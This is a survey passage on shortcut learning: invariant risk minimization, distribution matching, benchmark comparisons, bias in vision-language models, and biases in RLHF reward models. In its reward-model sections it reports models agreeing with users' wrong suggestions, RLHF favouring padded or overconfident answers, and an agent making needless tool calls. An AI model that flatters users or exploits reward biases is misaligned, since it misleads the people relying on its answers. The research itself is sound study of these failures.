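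*Distribution matching* instead requires the representation to have a similar distribution in every environment. CORAL penalises differences between the environments' feature covariances. Adversarial training adds a second network that predicts the environment from the representation, and trains the encoder to make this difficult. Neither penalty uses the labels, which causes problems when label frequencies differ between environments.

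Suppose half the scans at one hospital show pneumonia, but only a tenth at another. If the representation has the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses it will diagnose pneumonia equally often at both. Its error rates at the two hospitals must then add up to at least 40 percentage points. Requiring the distributions to match exactly would rule out even a feature that identified pneumonia perfectly, because that feature would be more common at the first hospital.

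Matching can also leave a shortcut in place. On Colored MNIST, red and green are about equally common in both training environments, so a representation of colour alone already matches across them. Matching the features separately within each label rules out colour, because the share of 0-labelled images with the usual colour is 90% in one environment and 80% in the other. Arjovsky later noted that within-label matching works here because the environments have the same mix of labels and digits. If one environment had mostly zeros and another mostly fours, matching would push the network to ignore the difference between their shapes.

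Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, argue that the right requirement depends on how the data arose:

| What must stay the same across environments | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| The distribution of the representation within each label | The label produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms |
| The label's distribution at each value of the representation (IRM's aim) | The features influence the label, and a hidden factor influences the features |
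| The overall distribution of the representation | A hidden factor influences both the label and some of the features |

The SaCRL method measures how badly a representation violates each requirement and gives most weight to the one it can satisfy best. On Colored MNIST with 5,000 images per training environment, test accuracy was 45.2% for SaCRL, 27.2% for ERM, 24.3% for REx and 21.3% for IRM, with standard deviations of 10 to 13 points.

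Behnam and Wang attribute IRM's poor result to its using the wrong requirement for a dataset in which the label determines the colour. But shape satisfies all three requirements on Colored MNIST, so the choice of requirement can't be the whole explanation. The difference between IRM and ERM is also smaller than the variation between runs. All four methods did worse than guessing, which suggests that the models kept relying largely on the colour shortcut throughout training.

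Matching becomes more restrictive as the number of environments grows. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, proved that under exact within-label matching, adding environments can never increase how much information the best representation retains about the label. Losing information is partly the aim, because it may come from shortcuts. To find out whether useful information is also lost, they trained networks on coloured and rotated digits from 3 to 17 environments and tested them on images where colour did not help predict the label.

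With a weak penalty, CORAL's accuracy peaked at 72.0% and fell to 69.4% with 17 environments. With a penalty 500 times as strong, it fell from 67.7% to 59.8%. The total number of training images stayed the same, so adding environments left fewer images in each. Noisier covariance estimates could therefore explain some of the decline.

### When the penalty accepts a shortcut

Kamath and colleagues found that IRM's practical penalty can prefer a predictor that violates the principle behind it. They changed the two-number task so that shape was right 90% of the time, and colour 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. At test, colour was right 10% of the time. The solutions differ in how confident they are when colour and shape agree or disagree:

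| Method | Score when they agree | Score when they disagree | Training losses | Loss at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full condition | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, zero penalty | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

Shape determines which label the scores favour, so all three methods predict the same labels and are right 90% of the time. Colour affects only their confidence. The solution with zero penalty still has a higher test loss than ERM.

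The penalty misses the problem because it checks only whether scaling all the scores together would help. In the first environment, the best scores would be 0.95 when the features agree and 0.38 when they disagree. The chosen scores are too high in one case and too low in the other, and the effects of these two errors on the slope cancel. The same happens in the second environment.

More environments of this kind would not help. The slope changes linearly with colour's reliability, so a predictor with zero slope in two environments has zero slope in all of them. Kamath and colleagues proved that the failure persists even with infinitely many training environments.

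Limited data makes this problem worse. Shape might predict the label correctly for 74% of the images in one sample and 76% in another by chance, and then even shape violates the exact condition. Kamath and colleagues call IRM extremely fragile to sampling for this reason.

A shortcut can satisfy even the full condition if there are too few environments. Suppose the digits have a watermark as well as a colour, and the errors of the two features are independent. Colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in the first environment and 80% in the second, and the watermark's rates are the reverse. Each feature alone is unstable, but their sum predicts the label equally well in both environments, so IRM does not rule it out. A third environment in which both features were less reliable would show that the sum is unstable too.

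Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM in a model with normally distributed features. For linear representations, IRM is guaranteed to discard the spurious features only if there are more training environments than spurious dimensions and some technical conditions hold. This requirement is hard to meet for photographs, because they can have many spurious features and a typical benchmark provides only a few training environments.

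Rosenfeld and colleagues also found, as Kamath and colleagues summarise, that a network with a nonlinear representation can come close to the best value of IRM's practical objective and still do no better than ERM in environments far from the training data. Their example relies on training environments that barely overlap, so the encoder can in effect memorise them.

Large networks can also satisfy the IRM and REx penalties, whatever features they use, by fitting every training example confidently, because the losses and their gradients are then close to zero in every environment. Group DRO has the same problem.

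The objective that the environments share also matters. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) studied an objective that rewards representations in which each class is compact and far from the others, with the added requirement that one solution be optimal in every training environment. A representation based only on an unstable feature met that requirement exactly, even though another feature always gave the right label. When the unstable feature's correlation with the label reversed, the classes stayed well separated but almost every prediction was wrong.

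### Inferring environments from pooled data

Many datasets do not record where each example came from. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL), which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel introduced in 2021, tries to reconstruct useful environments in three steps:

1. Train a reference model by ERM on the pooled data.
2. Divide the examples into two parts so that IRM's penalty for the reference model is as large as possible.
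3. Train a new model with IRM, using the two parts as environments.

On Colored MNIST, the reference model relies on colour. The division with the largest penalty puts the images whose colour matches the label in one part and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label correctly for every image in one part and for none in the other, while shape is still correct 75% of the time in both. IRM can discard colour more easily with these two parts than with the original environments.

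This works only because the reference model relied on the spurious feature. In Kamath and colleagues' second task, ERM relies on shape, so the same procedure would divide the images by whether shape matched the label, and IRM would then discard shape and keep colour. EIIL therefore depends on much the same assumption as Just Train Twice, that ordinary training learns the shortcut first.

No method can avoid such an assumption if it has only the pooled data. Consider two possible histories of the same dataset, in which half the images come from each source and the two features make their mistakes independently:

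| History | Feature | Right in source 1 | Right in source 2 | Right in pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is stable | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| | Colour | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Colour is stable | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| | Colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Each combination of shape, colour and label is as common in one pooled dataset as in the other. An algorithm given only the pooled data must therefore choose the same feature for both histories, and that feature will be wrong for at least one of them. Lin, Zhu and colleagues made this argument in general form in *ZIN* (2022) and showed that additional information, such as the time or place of collection, can make the stable feature identifiable if that information reveals how the other features vary.

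Matymov and colleagues describe a similar circular problem. A developer needs good environments to find out which correlations are spurious, but has to know this already to choose those environments. In their approach, the developer supplies a family of changes, such as rotations or new backgrounds, and the method learns during training which of them to apply. It also assumes that these changes don't alter the correct label.

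### Ordinary training as the benchmark

By 2020, researchers had proposed many methods for learning across environments, but had often tested them under different conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare these methods fairly. Their finding that carefully tuned empirical risk minimisation (ERM) matched or beat many specialised methods changed how researchers judged progress in the field.

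DomainBed holds out each environment in turn, training a network on the others and testing it on the one held out. One of its datasets, PACS, has 9,991 images of seven kinds of object in four environments: photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A network might train on the first three and be tested on sketches. The usual protocol sets aside 20% of each training environment for choosing hyperparameters, so the test environment doesn't influence the choice.

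Nguyen and colleagues list these accuracies for a ResNet-50 on four DomainBed datasets:

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% | 59.8% |
| IRM | 81.1% | 58.2% | 38.7% | 30.6% | 52.2% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 31.6% | 52.2% |
| CORAL | 83.5% | 66.0% | 43.8% | 39.2% | 58.1% |
| Fishr | 85.5% | 68.6% | 47.4% | 41.7% | 60.8% |

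Fishr, which makes the variance of the gradients similar across environments, was the only one of the four specialised methods with a higher average than ERM. Changing the pretrained encoder had a larger effect. ERM with a small vision transformer averaged 61.9%, although it did worse than the ResNet-50 on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras.

Nguyen and colleagues' own method, MESSI, uses the same transformer and averaged 66.2%. It divides the last part of the network into several experts, and each expert matches features only across the environments and classes it handles most. In a test on PACS, a network with experts but no matching reached 89.1%. Matching across all environments lowered this to 87.1%, while selective matching raised it to 90.9%.

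Behnam and Wang compared methods with a frozen ResNet-18, so that only the layers after it could change. On PACS, ERM and IRM both reached 62.2%, REx reached 62.0% and SaCRL reached 64.3%. On two other datasets, IRM was within half a percentage point of ERM. They chose the strength of the penalty by test accuracy, which should have favoured methods with a penalty, but neither IRM nor REx gained much from it. SaCRL's advantage disappeared when they trained the whole network and tested on photographs.

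The same question has come up for models that combine several kinds of input. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks to compare nine methods, including ERM, on six datasets. One of them, JAT, uses adversarial training to make features alike across environments. These are average accuracies after training on several environments, with the last column showing a model trained on the test environment itself:

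| Task | ERM | JAT | Best method | Trained on test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, from video and sound | 59.8% | 63.0% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons, from video and sound | 68.9% | 69.8% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9% | 70.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.1% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

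Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods offer only marginal gains. That fits the sentiment results, but the best method gained about 5 points on kitchen actions and 8 on motor faults. The rankings also change from task to task, which is a larger problem for a developer. MBCD was the best method for kitchen actions with video and sound but the worst for motor faults, where it did slightly worse than ERM.

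### Shortcuts in text

The benchmarks above do not show whether IRM fails to remove shortcuts or whether the benchmarks' environments don't reveal any. PACS varies image style, but its makers did not design it so that style would predict the object. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested IRM on text with environments designed to reveal a known shortcut. They trained only a linear classifier on the representation from a frozen language model, DistilBERT.

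The shortcuts arose in three ways. In some datasets the label determined an inserted word, and in others a hidden factor influenced both the word and the label. In the rest, selection created the correlation, as in the earlier bird collector example. The researchers chose which examples to keep so that a feature agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. The test set contained only examples where the feature and label disagreed.

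IRM did better than ERM on the test data in all nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The results for selection were:

| Task | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Is a book review helpful? | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| What is a news article about? | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Is a film a thriller or a romance? | 20.9% | 70.1% |

Across the nine combinations, IRM was 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate than ERM on new data with the training correlation, because it gave up a feature that was still useful there. IRM's gains on the test data tended to be larger when the two training environments differed more. When the environments were identical, IRM had no difference to detect and behaved like ERM.

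Grunenwald and colleagues also used real biographies, in which a person's gender is correlated with their profession. They set gender to match the profession's typical gender in 99% of examples in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the correlation at test. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

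A shortcut that had its own meaning was harder to remove without reducing accuracy on unaltered reviews. The researchers added actors' names to film reviews, so that Morgan Freeman's name usually appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones. With a strong penalty, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name rose from 57.4% to 67.1%, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. A weaker penalty raised overall test accuracy only from 73.9% to 74.5%.

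These results support IRM, but under favourable conditions. A linear classifier on a frozen representation has little capacity to memorise environments, and Grunenwald and colleagues knew the shortcut in advance. They needed each person's gender to create the environments for the biographies. A developer with that information could also balance the groups or use Group DRO, and the researchers did not compare IRM with either.

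## Large pretrained models and reward models

Most of the networks described so far learned one task from one labelled dataset. *Vision-language models* such as CLIP instead learn to match images with captions, using up to billions of pairs from the web. They can then classify images without further training, called *zero-shot* classification. A user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a truck", and the model picks the class whose caption representation is most similar to the image's.

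Such broad data should contain more examples where any single shortcut fails, and better pretraining has raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. But web data also contains strong correlations, and a zero-shot model is used without the task-specific training in which a developer could correct them.

### Size, data and curation in 194 models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tests 194 public vision-language models from 16 families. The models have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and training sets of 13 million to 12.8 billion examples.

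All the tests were zero-shot and measured accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars. UrbanCars consists of composite pictures, and the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. The background and an added object, such as a traffic light or a cow, are both possible shortcuts. The combinations of car type, background type and object type form eight groups.

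The table gives rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings of the models agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated:

| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Good results on ImageNet did not guarantee good results on UrbanCars. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%.

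Larger models did better mainly on the easier UrbanCars pictures. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and the object both matched the car, and 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Training set size correlated with accuracy about equally in the two cases (0.53 and 0.54). Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context agrees with the label.

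These correlations do not establish causes, because developers choose a model's size, data and training procedure together. A company that can afford a very large model may also have better data. Sarridis and colleagues therefore compared models that differed in size but shared a family, training set, image resolution and patch size. They found 11 groups of such models, which gave 26 pairs. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 pairs, by 2.6 percentage points on average. On UrbanCars it did better in 12 pairs and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

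That average is weak evidence that increasing model size lowers worst-group accuracy. The pairs overlap, since a set of four models forms six pairs, and the results vary widely. In one set, worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, 70.0% and 78.4% as the models grew. The largest model did worse than the smallest in all five sets trained on WebLI, a Google dataset, but in only one of the other six. The drop may therefore be specific to certain model families.

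The correlation between data size and worst-group accuracy comes partly from models that could hardly recognise anything. Among models trained on unfiltered web data from CommonPool, those with the least data, 13 million examples, had an ImageNet accuracy of only 3.8%. Their average worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 21.2%, compared with 40.7% for models trained on 128 million examples, 62.0% for a billion and 60.8% for 12.8 billion. The average therefore did not improve beyond a billion examples.

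Sarridis and colleagues also report that curation improved worst-group accuracy by up to 25 points. This figure compares models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B dataset (78.7%) with models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B (54.1%). But DFNDR-2B combines filtering with *dataset reinforcement*, which adds training signals from other models. Models trained on DFN-2B, which is only filtered, averaged 62.8%. About 9 of the 25 points are therefore associated with filtering, and the other 16 with reinforcement or other differences between the models.

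In another comparison, models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B did no better on UrbanCars than models trained on the unfiltered CommonPool-1B. Both averaged 62.0%, although the models trained on filtered data were 23 points more accurate on ImageNet. However, in seven sets of models matched on family, resolution and patch size, larger and curated datasets tended to give better results. To isolate the effect of curation, researchers would have to train one architecture in the same way on curated and uncurated versions of a dataset.

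### Errors that are not shortcuts

Low accuracy on unusual images does not prove that a model used a shortcut. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) examined CounterAnimals, a benchmark that divides animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set with less typical backgrounds. CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones.

To find the cause of each error, they grouped similar patches of the image, blocked the model's attention to each group in turn, and measured how much this weakened the match with the predicted label. They attributed only 6.2% of the errors on easy images and 7.3% of those on hard images to the background. In most errors, the model confused similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

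Large changes in background still affect accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 new settings, and CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. For a few classes it fell by more than 50 points, while for others it hardly changed.

In zero-shot tests, the wording of the captions can also lower accuracy on one group. If the model matches too many images to the captions for country cars, it will do badly on city cars against any background. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated their tests with 80 caption templates, the correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The correlation with data size was still higher, at 0.49.

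### How often concepts appear together

A collection procedure can include plenty of brooms and plenty of beaches but almost no brooms on beaches. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured such gaps in LAION's 400 million captions. For two words a and b, they computed the *pointwise mutual information*,

PMI = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

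where P(a, b) is the probability that both words appear in a caption. PMI is zero if the words appear together as often as chance predicts. In the Waterbirds training set, the PMI of "waterbird" and "water" would be 1.3, and that of "waterbird" and "land" −2.7. Because the formula divides by the frequency of each word, it separates rare combinations from rare concepts.

Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an ImageNet object with a second concept, and asked CLIP to name the object. Accuracy rose with PMI, with a correlation of 0.97. Each prediction is either right or wrong, so this correlation must describe averages over many images, and it measures the regularity of the trend rather than its size. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. With larger models trained on the same data, this gap shrank only from 14.8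 to 13.4 points.

Images of rare combinations might be harder for other reasons, such as errors in the generated images, so Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs. Accuracy still depended on how often the two concepts had appeared together in the captions, with a correlation of 0.75 and a gap of 10 points.

Fine-tuning CLIP on edited photographs of this kind reduced the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs. It barely changed the correlation on the generated images, so the model had not learned to handle rare combinations in general.

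The weakness carried over to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images using CLIP's representation. Its accuracy on two sets of questions correlated with PMI at 0.70 and 0.62. LLaVA also tended to answer "yes" when a question mentioned concepts that often appear together, whatever the right answer was.

### SpuriVerse

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in models that answer questions about images, without deciding in advance which shortcuts to test. They started with 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers kept the errors that a spurious feature could explain, such as judging that someone is skiing because they carry ski poles.

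For each remaining question, the researchers generated ten images with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept the question if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. This left 124 spurious patterns.

None of 15 models, all released by early 2025, scored above 37.9% on the original questions, where guessing would get 40.7%. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored between 64% and 85%. The selection of the original questions exaggerates this weakness, because every one had already misled GPT-4o. On the newly generated images with the spurious features, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 15.3% to 47.0%, and the best model reached 51.5%.

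Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on some of the patterns and tested them on others. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL, a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Fine-tuning data | Unseen spurious patterns | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original spurious examples | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated spurious examples | 78.4% | 67.2% |
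| Generated spurious and ordinary examples | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning on some patterns therefore helped with unseen ones. The improvement came from the content of the data, since fine-tuning on a similar number of ordinary questions did not help. Each test used only about 25 unseen patterns, but accuracy on generated images of those patterns rose by a similar amount, from 41.9% to 75.6%.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as a general ability to look beyond shortcuts. The models may also have learned to reject the answer that the most conspicuous feature suggests. Doing so works on SpuriVerse but would produce errors on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is often right. The 14-point loss on such questions is consistent with this explanation. Adding ordinary examples to the fine-tuning data recovered about half of the loss but removed some of the gain.

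Changing the prompt helped less. Telling GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features before answering raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary questions by only 2 points.

### How preference data rewards length

Representation bias can also affect the training signal. A *reward model* is usually a language model adapted to score answers. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has chosen the better one. Training usually minimizes the logistic loss from the earlier linear example, with the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's as the margin. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

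*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that the longer answer is chosen in 56% to 63% of pairs in public preference datasets. Length therefore predicts the choice only weakly, but it is easy to extract. Some of this preference is reasonable, because a longer answer can be more complete. The problem arises when the reward model scores an answer higher for length that adds nothing.

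Suppose annotators prefer the longer of two answers 60% of the time, and a reward model's only input is which answer is longer. The reward model's loss is lowest when it scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. RLHF usually includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original language model. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 0.1 and two equally good answers were equally likely at first, the longer one becomes about 58 times as likely as the other, so it would make up about 98% of the cases in which the language model produces one of the two.

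### Biases that persist

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four near the top of the field and one older. To test for length bias, they had a language model pad correct answers to school mathematics questions from an average of 171 words to 477. The older model gave the padded answers higher scores. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data against length bias, but this reversed the bias instead of removing it. Those models gave the padded answers lower scores and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one.

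All five models also preferred confident answers. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The order of multiple-choice options affected their scores too. If a user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions where they had identified the right answer without the suggestion.

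To correct a bias without retraining, Fein and colleagues took the average difference between representations with and without a feature such as padding, as Lampinen and colleagues had done, and scaled it to a length of 1. They then used this direction p to replace each representation h with

h − (p · h)p,

which removes everything along that direction before the last layer computes the score.

In the older model, this reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 on a separate benchmark. When the five models each picked the best of 64 answers to a mathematics question, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

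The same method sometimes removed useful information. The researchers had the reward models choose between statements of low, medium and high confidence, and measured the correlation between these choices and the correctness of the answers. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The researchers also could not reduce agreement with users' wrong suggestions by removing a direction without reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses.

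### Correcting one bias and shifting another

Correcting the reward for one feature can push a language model toward another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model with 3 billion parameters by RLHF and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens (pieces of words) in an answer. They compared training without the length penalty (λ = 0) to training with a strong one (λ = 8), using four runs for each:

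| Measure | Without length penalty | With strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but more confident and less factually accurate, though accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. RLHF without the length penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes. One likely reason for the rise in confidence is that expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models already give confident answers higher scores. The length penalty could have caused both changes directly, so the experiment does not show that the rise in confidence caused the loss of accuracy.

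A developer who tested only the corrected reward model could miss such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always reveal it, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They constructed four cases that share the same test data, reward model and correction but start from different language models. The test scores are identical in all four, although the correction succeeds in some cases and does harm in others.

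To tell these cases apart, a developer has to generate answers by optimising against the original and corrected rewards, then measure the answers' quality and other features. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported all of this evidence.

Pooling different prompts can also hide a failure. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer models favoured shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them the correlation was further from zero than before. RLHF changes the probability of answers to a given prompt, so the correlation within prompts is the one that affects training.

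### Changing the representation

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the spurious information before training the reward model. Their method, CARD, first trains an encoder to compress each text into two sets of numbers from which a decoder can reconstruct it. A penalty based on HSIC, the measure of dependence that ReBias uses, makes the first set independent of a known spurious feature. The reward model then takes only that set as input.

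Ng and colleagues proved that this separation can recover all the information unrelated to the spurious feature, if the feature affects the rest of the representation strongly enough. This guarantee is suitable when the feature is unrelated to quality. But if better answers tend to be longer, a representation independent of length must lose some information about quality.

They tested the method on two artificial biases. In one, the phrase "Yes, you are right" usually accompanied the correct answer in training. In the other, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The researchers then weakened or reversed these correlations at test and recorded each method's lowest accuracy:

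| Reward model | Agreement phrase | Colour and size |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 31% |
| CARD | 63% | 60% |
| Random scores | 49% | 49% |

CARD's accuracy was much higher than the ordinary reward model's but not far above guessing. On the shoe reviews, a reward model that received both sets of numbers reached 55%, so most of the improvement came from the new encoder and only 5 points from discarding the spurious set. Discarding it had a larger effect on a separate measure of bias, which fell from 0.42 to 0.15.

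Ng and colleagues also proved a result for when the developer doesn't know the spurious feature. If several annotators judge answers by partly different criteria, a model can, under certain conditions, recover the criteria they all share. This would not remove a preference for length that every annotator has.

### Reweighting the preference data

Wang and colleagues kept the model and the loss the same and changed the weights of the training pairs. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents the same answers in plain and elaborate styles. In its easy part, the correct answer is the longer or more heavily formatted one, and in its hard part the wrong answer is. For each of 74,508 training pairs, they estimated how a larger weight would change the model's loss on each part. They then calculated weights that should raise the loss on the easy part and lower it on the hard part, and retrained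 a reward model with 9 billion parameters:

| Test | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench, equal styles | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench, average | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The new weights greatly reduced the influence of style without making the model more accurate overall. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights, and for these the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected answers. Swapping a label changes what the model has to fit, so its effect need not fade the way a positive weight's can.

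The improvement clearly came from the data, because the same weights also reduced the bias in models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, though they helped less in a model from a different family. But Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target for the weights and to test the result, so the gain on its hard part may overstate the benefit elsewhere. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when they chose their settings.

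The reweighting had a serious side effect on safety questions that a model should answer, with accuracy on the easy ones falling from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers traced much of the drop to a small class of training pairs where the rejected answer was a short refusal. In these pairs, the longer answer is often preferred because it is helpful, so penalizing length can also remove evidence that a full answer is better than a needless refusal.

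A more detailed target with separate goals for each subject raised accuracy on the hard part by 10.2 points and the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points, but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points.

### Choosing a tool from an irrelevant cue

Shortcuts can also affect what a model does before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to use web search and a Python interpreter. The training set contained 500 factual questions, which usually call for search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually call for Python. The model received a reward only when its final answer was correct.

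In one experiment, the researchers put a label resembling a web index number in front of every factual question, then added it to new mathematics problems. Adding the label raised the share of searches from 0.9% to 40.1% on a set of school problems and from 2.7% to 22.6% on harder problems. Accuracy on the school problems fell only from 84.4% to 83.0%, so a test of final answers would barely have revealed the needless searches.

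In the reverse experiment, cues that resembled programming code accompanied the mathematics problems in training, but they caused few additional Python calls on factual questions. Yang and colleagues relate this to what the model learned during training, when its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% while its accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. The model may form a shortcut to a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well.

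The cue's meaning also mattered. Code-like cues on the factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, although they were just as predictive as the web label. Pretraining had probably made the link between a web label and a search easier to learn.

Changing the data and changing the reward both removed the shortcut. The data experiment used another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer. When all the training examples with this cue were factual questions, the cue raised searches on the harder mathematics problems by 21.7 points. The increase was 11.7 points when 80% of those examples were factual questions, and it disappeared at 70%.

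With the data unchanged, they instead subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each tool call that a separate language model judged unnecessary. The increase in searches then fell to 0.3 points or less for every cue, and accuracy on mathematics did not fall. But those problems require no searches, so this result does not show whether the penalty also discourages useful searches on factual questions. The experiments used only one model and one training run per setting.
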